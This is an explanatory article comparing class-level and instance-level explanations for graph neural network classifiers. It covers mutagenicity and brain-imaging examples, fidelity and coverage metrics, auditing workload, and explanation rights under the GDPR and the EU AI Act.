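# Class-level explanations for graph neural networks: how they differ from instance-level explanations and why they matter in high-stakes use

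## Graph classifiers and two kinds of explanation

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes linked by edges. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and payment networks and online discussions can be represented as graphs too. A graph classifier is a graph neural network that assigns one class to a whole graph, such as "mutagenic" for a compound that causes mutations and "non-mutagenic" for one that does not. The classifier does not explain its predictions, so researchers have built tools that produce two kinds of explanation. An instance-level explanation identifies the parts of one graph that led to the prediction on that graph. A class-level explanation describes what makes the classifier predict a given class in general, for any input graph.

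The difference matters most where a wrong prediction can hurt someone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists finance, healthcare and drug discovery among the high-stakes uses of these networks. Advocates of class-level explanations argue that a person can check a few patterns faster than thousands of individual cases. Others want a reason for each decision, or would only use a classifier with built-in explanations. Comparing these positions requires some knowledge of what a graph classifier computes and exactly what each kind of explanation describes.

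### From a molecule to a class

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bound to two oxygens) attached to one of them. Without its hydrogens, it has nine atoms and nine bonds. A program stores it as two tables. The adjacency matrix $A$ has nine rows and nine columns, with a 1 wherever two atoms share a bond and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per atom. In *XGNN*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on nitro compounds, using seven entries in each row of $X$, one for each element in the data, with a 1 in the column for the atom's own element. They left out bond types for simplicity, so the classifier treats single and double bonds the same.

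The network then works in layers. In every layer each atom passes a vector of numbers to its neighbours and updates its own vector with what arrives, a procedure that researchers call message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break a layer into three steps:

$$m_{ij}^{l}=\mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1},h_j^{l-1},r_{ij}),\qquad M_i^{l}=\mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l}: j\in N(i)\}),\qquad h_i^{l}=\mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l},h_i^{l-1})$$

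Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for atom $i$ after layer $l$, $r_{ij}$ is the type of the bond between atoms $i$ and $j$, and $N(i)$ is the set of atom $i$'s neighbours. Designs differ in the three functions. In the graph convolutional network, one of the most popular designs, a layer computes $H^{(k)}=\sigma(\tilde{A}H^{(k-1)}W^{(k)})$. Each atom's new vector is a scaled sum of its own old vector and those of its neighbours, multiplied by a table of learned weights $W^{(k)}$ and put through a simple non-linear function $\sigma$. Training adjusts the weights until the final predictions match the known classes.

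After one layer, the nitrogen's vector carries information about both oxygens and the neighbouring carbon. After two layers, that carbon's vector also carries information about the oxygens. With $k$ layers, an atom's vector carries information only about atoms within $k$ bonds. The carbon at the far end of the ring is four bonds from the nitrogen, so in a three-layer network its vector carries no information about which element is at the nitrogen's position.

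At this point the network holds nine vectors, and a class for the whole molecule needs one. Pooling (many authors write READOUT) merges them:

$$h^{G}=\mathrm{READOUT}(\{h_v : v\in G\})$$

The merging function is usually a sum, average or maximum, because the result must not depend on the order in which the atoms are listed. One or more ordinary layers then turn $h^{G}$ into a probability for each class.

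The classifier in *XGNN* has three message-passing layers, with vectors of length 32, 48 and 64, followed by an average over all atoms and two final layers. It reached 96.3% accuracy on its training data. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives 6,944 weights, not counting the constants that such layers usually add. That is tiny for a modern machine learning model, but nobody can tell from the weights whether a nitro group makes the classifier more or less likely to call a molecule mutagenic. Nobody can tell from the accuracy either, since two classifiers can agree on nearly every molecule and rely on different features. If chlorine is rare among the mutagens in the training data, a classifier can do well by treating chlorine as a sign of safety. Yuan and colleagues worry that someone who does not know which chemical groups drive the predictions cannot check them against the rules of chemistry.

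### What each kind of explanation claims

Write $f(G)$ for the class that the classifier predicts for graph $G$, and $p_c(G)$ for the probability it gives to class $c$.

An instance-level explanation concerns one graph. Given $G$ with $f(G)=c$, the explainer returns a subgraph $G_S\subseteq G$, sometimes with a selection of node features, as the claimed reason that $f(G)=c$. This claim doesn't extend to any other graph, even one that contains $G_S$.

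A class-level explanation concerns the whole set $\mathcal{G}_c=\{G : f(G)=c\}$ of graphs that the classifier $f$ assigns to class $c$. It usually consists of class patterns $P_1,\dots,P_k$, each a subgraph, a generated graph or a rule. The strictest claim would be that $f(G)=c$ exactly when $G$ contains at least one of the patterns, but hardly any published paper claims this much. The usual claim is that the patterns account for most of the predictions or raise the probability of the class.

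Both definitions depend on the word "because", but neither includes a way to test it. The property to test is faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the classifier computes. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they measure proxies for it.

The terminology varies between papers. In the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) contrast instance-level methods with "model-level" ones, which explain general behaviour without reference to any particular input. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, prefer "local" and "global", and count an explanation as global even if it only accounts for predictions over one specific dataset. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, use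 "class-level" for explainers that look for patterns that are predictive across an entire class. The three terms usually cover the same methods, but not always. An account of what one hidden unit responds to is model-level but does not explain a class. A summary of a model's predictions for the 188 molecules in a test set is global in Kakkad and colleagues' sense, but may not hold for molecules outside that set.

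Some papers also use "global" more loosely. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues credit PGExplainer, an instance-level method, with "a global understanding" because it trains a single mask predictor on all the graphs, though it still produces one explanation per graph. Ying and colleagues use "global explanation of class c" for a composite made by aligning the explanations of several nodes in a class to a reference node and taking something like the median. Such a composite can be no better than the individual explanations it combines.

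### How an edge-mask explainer works

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, is the standard example of an instance-level explainer. It is a post-hoc explainer, meaning that one applies it to a classifier that has already finished training. The aim is to find a small subgraph that preserves as much as possible of what the full graph implies about the prediction. Formally, the method looks for the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the predicted label $Y$:

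$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the classifier is fixed, so the task is to find a subgraph on which the classifier's prediction is as certain as possible.

Trying every subgraph is out of the question for all but the smallest molecules. Nitrobenzene's nine bonds allow only 512 subsets, but a molecule with 31 bonds allows about two billion. Ying and colleagues therefore give each edge a dial instead of a switch. They multiply the adjacency matrix, entry by entry, by a mask $\sigma(M)$ whose values lie between 0 and 1, feed the weakened graph to the frozen classifier, and adjust the mask by gradient descent so as to minimise

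$$-\log p_c\big(A\odot\sigma(M),\,X\big)$$

plus a penalty on the total size of the mask and another that pushes its values towards 0 or 1. At the end they drop the edges with low values, and the rest is the explanation. For whole graphs the surviving edges need not hang together, so a chemist who wants a functional group may have to take the largest connected piece.

Tuning a mask instead of choosing subgraphs relies on a convexity assumption that does not hold for neural networks, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, though they report that the optimisation often finds good explanations anyway. Yuan and colleagues add in their survey that the mask may introduce evidence that was not in the original graph, since no real molecule has a bond at strength 0.4. A later analysis, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), clarifies the objective with a proof that treats a node's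 prediction as a sum of contributions from its neighbours, each equal to the neighbour's features times the gradient of the output with respect to them. Under that simplification, the best subgraph keeps exactly the edges with a positive contribution, however slight. Which of these edges a person sees would then depend on the size penalty and the cut-off, both of which the user sets.

### What comes back for a nitro compound

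Suppose a classifier gives nitrobenzene a probability of 0.90 for "mutagenic". An explanation accounts for that prediction, whether or not the compound really causes mutations. An edge-mask explainer might return values near 0.9 for the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, 0.8 for the bond between the nitrogen and the ring, and 0.2 or less around the ring. (The numbers are invented.) With a cut-off at 0.5, the explanation is the nitro group and the carbon attached to it. Published examples are similar, with GNNExplainer picking out carbon rings and the groups NO₂ and NH₂ on the molecules that Ying and colleagues show.

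That explains the prediction for nitrobenzene but not for other molecules. The same classifier may ignore a nitro group when chlorine is nearby, or predict "mutagenic" for compounds with no nitro group, for reasons this explanation doesn't show. To find out, someone would have to run the explainer on many more molecules and look for what the results have in common.

A class-level explainer takes the classifier and the class "mutagenic" as input, with no particular molecule, and might return a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. XGNN returned this pattern among others, some of which may not be real compounds. Such patterns describe the classifier's general tendency but don't explain its prediction for a single molecule. If a molecule contains two of the patterns, the explanation does not show which of them counted, and a molecule may contain none of them and still be classified as "mutagenic".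 Class-level patterns also need grounding, which means linking them to subgraphs that occur in real data. An instance-level explanation is already grounded because it is a piece of a real molecule.

Methods find class patterns in three ways. Some generate artificial graphs that the classifier gives a high probability of belonging to the class, building them either edge by edge, as in XGNN, or from ready-made chemical fragments, as in *MAGE* (2024). Others extract rules, typically by clustering the instance-level explanations of many real graphs and stating which combinations of clusters go with which class. A third group builds the patterns into the classifier, as Liu and colleagues do with a network that learns a weight for every pairing of a class with a candidate subgraph. Such a classifier is self-explainable because its explanation is part of how it predicts, whereas the first two kinds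 of method are post-hoc.

### Measuring an explanation

Coverage and precision are natural first measures of a class pattern. Coverage is the share of graphs assigned to the class by the classifier that contain the pattern. Precision is the share of graphs containing the pattern that the classifier assigns to the class.

$$\mathrm{coverage}(P,c)=\frac{|\{G: P\subseteq G,\ f(G)=c\}|}{|\{G: f(G)=c\}|}\qquad \mathrm{precision}(P,c)=\frac{|\{G: P\subseteq G,\ f(G)=c\}|}{|\{G: P\subseteq G\}|}$$

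Imagine 1,000 molecules, of which a classifier calls 500 mutagenic. All the counts below are invented.

| Pattern | Molecules containing it | Of these, predicted "mutagenic" | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-carbon ring | 900 | 470 | 94% | 52% |
| Nitro group on a ring | 260 | 240 | 48% | 92% |
| Amino group on a ring | 100 | 80 | 16% | 80% |
| Nitro or amino group on a ring | 325 | 290 | 58% | 89% |

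The ring covers nearly all the molecules but explains very little, because its precision is only 52% and the classifier labels half of all molecules "mutagenic" anyway. The nitro pattern is far more informative but misses more than half of the class. Adding the amino pattern raises coverage by ten percentage points rather than sixteen, because 30 of its 80 molecules also have a nitro group. The two patterns together still leave 210 predictions unexplained.

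Both counts use the classifier's predictions rather than laboratory results, which would only provide information about the chemistry. The classifier may not use a pattern even if the pattern has high coverage and high precision. If nitro groups and some other feature always appeared together in the data, they would have the same counts, and the classifier might be using only one of them.

To separate use from mere company, one can take the supposed reason away and see what happens. Fidelity scores do this. The survey by Yuan and colleagues sets out the common pair for instance-level explanations. Let $c_i$ be the class predicted for graph $G_i$, let $m_i$ mark the parts that the explanation selects, and let $G_i^{m_i}$ be the graph with only those parts and $G_i^{1-m_i}$ the graph without them. Over $N$ graphs,

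$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_{c_i}(G_i)-p_{c_i}(G_i^{1-m_i})\big)\qquad \mathrm{Fidelity}^{-}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_{c_i}(G_i)-p_{c_i}(G_i^{m_i})\big)$$

Fidelity+ should be high, because removing what matters ought to hurt the prediction. Fidelity− should be low, because what matters ought to suffice by itself. It can even go below zero, when the selected part alone gets a higher probability than the full graph. A second version of each score counts changes in the predicted class instead of changes in probability. Alongside the pair goes sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

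$$\mathrm{Sparsity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\Big)$$

where $|m_i|$ is the number of selected parts and $|M_i|$ the number of parts in the graph. For nitrobenzene, an explanation made up of the three bonds around the nitrogen has a sparsity of $1-3/9$, or about 0.67. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35 without those bonds and to 0.80 with nothing else, Fidelity+ is 0.55 and Fidelity− is 0.10 (again with invented probabilities).

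A larger explanation removes more of the graph and so tends to raise Fidelity+ whatever it contains, which is why the survey compares methods at equal sparsity. On artificial graphs with a planted shape, at a sparsity of 0.7, SubgraphX, a method that searches through connected subgraphs, reached a Fidelity+ of 0.86. GNNExplainer, a widely used method, reached 0.50, hardly better than the 0.49 from selecting parts at random. The random score is the more troubling result, because it means that deleting an arbitrary 30% of the graph cut the classifier's confidence by about half or more. Some of that drop probably occurs because the damaged graph is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and Fidelity+ does not separate this effect from the loss of parts the classifier relied on. A Fidelity+ value therefore means little without a random baseline for comparison.

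Removal also works for class patterns. Liu and colleagues mask the patterns with the highest weights for a class and measure how much the predictions change. For a rule $r$ that assigns classes by itself, researchers also use "fidelity" to mean agreement, the share of graphs on which $r(G)=f(G)$. Agreement is easy to compute but is weaker evidence than removal, because a rule can match the classifier's answers while reaching them in a different way.

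### The test collections

Three graph datasets appear often in this literature. One of them, MUTAG, has 188 molecules, with an average of 17.9 atoms and 19.8 bonds in TU Dortmund's table. The molecules are aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so each has a nitro group and a benzene-type or related ring system. Each is labeled by its effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. According to *Literature Review* (2022), an overview of graph methods in chemistry, 125 have high mutagenic activity and 63 have little or none.

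If every molecule in MUTAG is a nitro compound, the presence of a nitro group cannot separate the two classes. For a perfect classifier, the pattern NO₂ would have a coverage of 100% and a precision of 125 in 188, or 66%, the same as calling every molecule mutagenic. The classifier must use something else, such as the number of nitro groups, their position, or the rest of the molecule. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that the original 1991 study linked higher mutagenicity to three or more fused rings, among other features. An explainer that returns NO₂ for MUTAG may therefore match what chemists expect without identifying what the classifier uses.

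Mutagenicity is larger than MUTAG, with 4,337 molecules averaging 30.3 atoms and 30.8 bonds. It has the same two classes and uses the same bacterium. The names are easy to confuse. Ying and colleagues call the larger set "MUTAG", and *MAGE* lists it as "Mutag" in its table of datasets. The number of molecules is the safest way to tell which set an experiment used.

BA-2Motifs is an artificial dataset of 1,000 graphs with 25 nodes each, according to PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.BA2MotifDataset*. Every graph starts from a random Barabási–Albert network, in which new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones. Half of the graphs then get a "house" (a square with a triangle on top), and the other half get a ring of five nodes. This added shape alone determines the class. The survey by Yuan and colleagues lists 800 graphs, but the released set has 1,000.

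Because the designers planted the reason for each label, researchers can compare an explanation with a known answer, which they can't do with any set of real molecules. But the known answer describes how the data were built, and a classifier may have learned a shortcut instead. A house has six edges and a five-node ring has five, so a network that detected only the extra edge might classify the graphs just as well. An explainer that accurately identified this shortcut would score lower for missing the house.

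## The case for checking a few class patterns instead of many single cases

An explanation makes a classifier safer only if someone reads it and decides whether the classifier's reasons are acceptable. In *XGNN*, Yuan and colleagues describe the ultimate goal of explaining a model as verifying and understanding it, and people have to do the verifying by hand. With instance-level explanations, an expert may have to check many cases before trusting the classifier, which is slow or infeasible. Class-level explanations are more general, so they should need less human supervision. Liu and colleagues make the same argument five years later, calling instance-level explanations "costly to verify at scale". They consider class patterns most valuable where experts are scarce or the problem is very complex.

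A toy problem in *XGNN* clearly shows how checking a few class patterns can be easier than checking many single cases. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate graphs that contain a cycle from graphs that don't, and it reached 97.8% accuracy on its training data. Those graphs average 28 nodes and 30 edges, so reading explanations for them one at a time would be tedious. XGNN generated a handful of much smaller patterns. Every pattern for "cyclic" contained a cycle and no pattern for "acyclic" did, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that the classifier very likely detects cycles. The patterns don't quite prove this. The classifier receives each node's number of neighbours and averages over the nodes, and in a connected graph this average is below two exactly when there is no cycle. A classifier that had learned only this average could produce the same patterns, but it would misclassify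 some disconnected graphs.

The argument is stronger if the classifier changes often. Retraining produces new weights, so approval of the old classifier is little evidence that the new one is sound. A team that retrains every month has to repeat the verification every month, and it might skip the work entirely unless a method cuts the reading from weeks to hours.

### How many single explanations would be enough?

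Nobody has to read every explanation to find a fault. A random sample will do, and its size depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a fault affects a share $p$ of graphs. One random explanation misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ of them all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one affected case, that has to fall to 0.05:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

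The last column of the table assumes that a checker spends two minutes on each explanation, which is a guess.

| Share of graphs affected | Random explanations needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

A fault that affects one graph in a thousand would occur about a thousand times in a classifier that screens a million compounds. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of graphs. In a fixed set like Mutagenicity, which has 4,337 molecules, a fault at that rate affects about four molecules, and a checker would need around 2,300 explanations.

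All these figures assume that, in every affected case, the explanation shows the fault and the checker recognises it. If this happens in only half of the affected cases, $p$ drops to $p/2$, and the number of explanations needed rises from 299 to 598. Checking more explanations can therefore make up for weak ones, as long as they sometimes reveal the fault.

A short list of class patterns has no such remedy. Checking twenty patterns at ten minutes each takes a little over three hours, far less than the 100 hours for a fault at 0.1%, but this saves work only if the faulty pattern is on the list. If there is an 80% chance that it is, and a 90% chance that the checker then recognises it, the chance of catching the fault is 72%. Rereading the list more carefully can raise that to 80% at most. No formula gives the 80%, because it depends on how the explainer chose its patterns.

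Ranking class patterns by coverage makes rare faults easy to miss, because a pattern that applies to one graph in a thousand will be near the bottom. A generator like XGNN instead searches for patterns that get a high probability for the class, so it could in principle find one that is rare in the data or absent from it. A checker who samples single cases can only see faults that some graph in the pool triggers. Finding faults that sampling would miss, rather than saving time, may be the best reason to want class patterns.

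### What has to be true of the patterns

The argument has four premises: the patterns are faithful to the classifier, they cover the class, a person can judge them, and judging them takes less effort than judging single cases. Its own advocates have found problems with some of these premises.

Yuan and colleagues admit in *XGNN* that class-level explanations are "less precise" than instance-level ones, meaning that they give less detail about individual predictions. Liu and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested ProtGNN and PGIB, two earlier classifiers that learn typical patterns for each class, by hiding the patterns with the highest weights. For ProtGNN on Mutagenicity, the average probability of the correct class fell by no more than 0.01 percentage points, so someone who had approved those patterns would have approved something the classifier hardly used.

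A list of class patterns has to be longer to cover more of a classifier's predictions. On MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules, the classifier that Liu and colleagues built draws on 100 subgraphs, and the top 25 or so are enough to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. At two minutes each, a chemist could read all 188 single explanations in a little over six hours, so reading the patterns instead doesn't save much time here. It would save far more on a collection of 100,000 molecules if the list stayed about as short. That is far from certain when a larger collection contains more kinds of molecule.

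It is unclear whether people can judge the patterns. Yuan and colleagues concede in their survey that generated patterns, which may not exist in the real world, can be hard to understand. XGNN's only chemical rule for its molecules is that no atom may have more bonds than its valency allows. If a pattern shows a molecule that cannot exist, a chemist has no measurements to compare it with and cannot tell whether "mutagenic" is the right answer. Yuan and colleagues also note that chemistry and biology have many unsolved questions, so even an expert may not know whether a strange but possible pattern is a fault or a discovery.

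There is little evidence on how much effort class-level explanations save. Liu and colleagues say that these explanations reduce the cognitive load on users, but the survey they cite supports this with an argument about how much supervision each kind of explanation needs, not with a measurement. The experiments in *XGNN* involve no human checkers. We can still estimate how slow people would have to be for the saving to disappear. To find a fault that occurs in 1% of cases, a checker needs 598 minutes to review 299 single explanations. Checking a list of 25 patterns is faster if each pattern takes less than 24 minutes, which seems likely. For a fault that occurs in 10% of cases, the limit is a little over two minutes per pattern, so checking the patterns could easily be slower.

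The main weakness in the argument for checking class patterns is that they save the most time on rare faults, which are also the faults that a short list of patterns is most likely to leave out.

Yuan and colleagues recommend in the survey that people combine the two kinds of explanation. One way could be to check the class patterns first, then check individual explanations only for graphs the patterns don't cover. Suppose the patterns are sound and cover 90% of the graphs, and a fault that affects 1% of all graphs lies entirely in the other 10%. The fault then affects one in ten of the uncovered graphs, so 29 random explanations are enough instead of 299. This only works if a program can find the patterns in real graphs, and it misses any fault among the covered graphs, where a molecule may contain an approved pattern that the classifier didn't use.

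### Who does the checking, and when

A developer who checks a classifier before release is in the best position to use class patterns, because they have the training data and the weights and can retrain if something looks wrong. *XGNN* gives a possible example. The patterns for "non-mutagenic" often contained chlorine, but in other runs the generator also produced chlorine compounds that the classifier labeled "mutagenic". *XGNN* suggests putting more emphasis on chlorine compounds in training but doesn't report doing so, and whether this would have helped is unknown.

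An outside auditor may not be able to see a classifier's weights, but could still run XGNN, which needs only the probabilities the classifier returns for the graphs it is given, a list of the possible atoms, and some chemical rules. Methods that use gradients need the model itself. A classifier like the one by Liu and colleagues learns its patterns during training, so an auditor can inspect them afterward but can't add them to a classifier trained another way.

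A regulator would probably see class patterns in a file that the developer submits. Such a file has room for twenty patterns but hardly for 3,000 single explanations, which is a practical reason to prefer the patterns. But the developer chooses what goes into the file and could easily leave out an awkward pattern. The regulator would need to know how the explainer selected the patterns and, ideally, run the explainer again.

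All of these people are deciding whether to trust a classifier in general. But a doctor who has to act on one patient's result must decide whether to trust that result, and a list of patterns that somebody approved a year earlier may not be enough to go on.

### Uses in medicine, security and auditing

Researchers have tried class patterns in several high-stakes fields, but it is hard to find a case where anyone released, rejected or repaired a graph classifier because of those patterns.

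Brain imaging is well suited to class-level explanations because researchers divide each brain into the same regions. They treat the regions as nodes and use the strength of the connections between them as edge weights. Region 12 in one patient then corresponds to region 12 in every other patient, unlike atom 12 in two different molecules. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Connectome-Based Brain Disorder Analysis* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses a learned mask much like GNNExplainer's, but with one mask for all the subjects in a dataset instead of one for each subject. The researchers chose a shared mask because people with the same disorder tend to have similar patterns of connection, and a pattern shared by the group should be less affected by one bad scan.

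The study applied the method to three datasets, covering HIV (70 subjects), bipolar disorder (97) and Parkinson's disease (754). In the HIV data, each brain has 90 regions, which gives 4,005 possible connections. One shared mask therefore has 4,005 values to check, compared with 280,350 for 70 separate masks. Because the mask covers both patients and healthy controls, it shows which connections help to distinguish the two groups and is not strictly an explanation of one class. It highlighted the anterior cingulate and paracingulate gyri and the inferior frontal gyrus, where earlier studies had found differences in patients.

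Cui and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the method finds meaningful biomarkers. But, as with nitro groups in MUTAG, it is weak evidence about what the classifier computes. They also applied the shared pattern to the scans as a mask and trained the classifier further. Average accuracy rose from 82.1% to 84.3% for HIV and from 73.2% to 76.3% for bipolar disorder, but these gains are small compared with the spread of 11 to 13 points between test runs. The shared pattern did change the classifier, but automatically, without a person having to approve it first.

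*BrainGNN* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose between individual and group patterns. Its classifier scores the regions of each brain and keeps the highest-scoring ones. An optional extra term in training can make the scores more similar across subjects. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that the selected regions match earlier evidence on autism. When the extra term is used, however, agreement between subjects is partly a product of the training, so it isn't independent evidence that their brains share a pattern.

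These patterns also serve a different purpose from the one Yuan and colleagues have in mind. *The Combination of a Graph Neural Network Technique and Brain Imaging*, a 2023 review, describes explanations in this field as a way to extract biomarkers and find important brain regions. A neuroscientist who uses them to learn about the disease has to assume that the classifier is sound, which someone verifying the classifier can't do.

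In malware detection, the graph represents a program, with blocks of instructions as nodes and jumps between them as edges. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, warn that missed malware and misleading explanations both have severe consequences. Their own method explains one program at a time, down to single instructions. The closest the paper comes to class patterns is an earlier framework described in its literature review. That framework runs instance-level explainers on known malicious and harmless programs, stores the important subgraphs as signatures, and searches each new program for them. Security analysts have long worked with signatures, so the format should suit them. But a match shows only that the new program contains a subgraph that an explainer marked as important in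 an earlier one.

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) comes closest to an actual audit, but it deals with a different task. It explains classifiers that label the nodes of one large graph, such as the papers in a citation network, and its class patterns are lists of input features (often words) instead of subgraphs. For each class, GRAFT takes ten nodes that differ as much as possible in the classifier's internal representation, uses gradients to score how much each feature contributed to the class, and averages the scores into a ranking. Sahoo and Mishra propose that an auditor read the top features for each class and flag any that have no sensible connection with it.

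To test this, they planted a fault by adding an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the others. They then trained a new classifier and looked for the feature in the ranking. It came first in nine of eleven combinations of dataset and network design, and second and third in the other two. The test is useful because the right answer is known, which is rare in an audit. But the fault is easy to find. A random node from the affected class has a 95% chance of carrying the planted feature, so with $p=0.95$ the formula for single explanations gives $n=1$. Under the same assumption as before, a checker would need to read only one explanation. In a harder version on a citation network, 60% of the class carried the feature and GRAFT still ranked it in the top 20, but four single explanations would have been enough. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting the most frequent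 features in the class, without looking at the classifier, would also have found the fault.

Their retraining results matter more for an auditor's workload. They trained each classifier five times with different random starting weights and data splits, then compared the top 20 features. GRAFT always gives the same list for a fixed classifier, so any differences come from the retraining. The overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged between 0.13 and 0.46 depending on the dataset. At 0.13, two lists of 20 share only about five features, so an auditor who had approved all 20 for a class would have about 15 new ones to judge after the next training run.

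## The case for explaining each decision

An applicant who has just been refused a loan wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal, and whether the bank has those facts right. A list of approved class patterns is little help to her because both questions are about one graph. They call for an instance-level explanation.

### One class, different reasons

Suppose a bank turns every loan application into a small graph whose nodes are the applicant, her accounts, her address and the people she exchanges money with. Suppose also that a graph classifier labels 400 of 1,000 applications "refuse", and a class-level explainer returns two patterns for that class. In one, the applicant shares an address with someone who has defaulted on a loan. In the other, money leaves her account and comes back through two other accounts.

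| Pattern | Applications containing it | Of these, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Address shared with a defaulter | 250 | 220 |
| Circular payments | 160 | 140 |
| Both | 42 | 40 |

Together the patterns cover 320 of the 400 refusals, or 80%, which would be a good result for a class-level explanation. But 80 refused applicants have neither pattern in their graph. Another 40 have both and cannot tell which one counted. The patterns therefore leave 120 refusals, or 30%, without a clear reason.

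Even applicants with exactly one pattern can't be sure it explains their refusal. Of the 750 applicants who don't share an address with a defaulter, the classifier refuses 180, or 24%. If other reasons for refusal are just as common among the 250 who do share one, the classifier would have refused about 60 of them anyway. That is more than a quarter of the 220 refusals that the address pattern seems to explain.

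The best argument for explaining each decision is that a sound classifier can still be given a wrong graph. The bank may have linked the applicant to a defaulter who moved out before she moved in. Studying why the classifier refuses people in general won't reveal that mistake, because the bank may want it to refuse people with such a link. But the applicant could spot the mistake at once if the bank showed her the link. Yuan and colleagues note in their survey that instance-level explanations are easier to understand because they use real inputs, and here the applicant knows the input better than the bank does.

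Some claims about a single decision are also easy to check. For example, the bank can test the claim "Without this link, the classifier would have approved the loan" by deleting the link and running the classifier again. A claim about a whole class needs evidence from many graphs.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, makes the same case in terms of rights in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without insight into why the company made it. The Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) adds in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

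### What European data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a machine alone to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

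For years it was unclear how much information that meant. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator had refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court in her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

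The Court of Justice held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A bank that uses a graph classifier therefore could not comply by sending applicants the message-passing equations and a file of weights. It also could not refuse by claiming that the network is too complicated to explain, since the Court held that complexity does not remove the duty.

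According to the ruling, an explanation of a credit profile may only need to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. In the example above, the bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her address had not matched a defaulter's.

Class-level explanations could also cover part of the "procedure and principles," since a bank could use class patterns to describe how the classifier generally works. But it would still have to explain how the classifier used the applicant's own data to reach its result, and patterns that do not occur in her graph can't explain that.

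An explanation made of a graph's edges may also reveal facts about other people. Telling the applicant about the shared address also tells her that a particular housemate defaulted on a loan. If a company believes that an explanation contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, the Court requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A generated class pattern has an advantage here because it contains nobody's records.

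These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The amendments were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She makes the demand to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not to the company that built it.

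Unlike the GDPR's restriction, Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, such as a loan officer who refuses an application after reading a classifier's output. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, excluding those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

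Annex III includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that a system falls outside the high-risk category when fraud detection is its main purpose. Someone whose account a bank freezes after a fraud alert may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86. If an analyst reviewed the alert and made the decision, the decision may also fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. The right to an explanation is thus weak in fraud detection, one of the uses for which graphs seem most natural.

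Article 86 also leaves a gap for medical uses. If a classifier that diagnoses a brain disorder is high-risk, that is normally because it is a medical device. Medical devices come under Annex I, which Article 86 does not mention.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to have practical effect. The right it creates has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect a few days earlier, didn't postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the right depends on that classification. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), those rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

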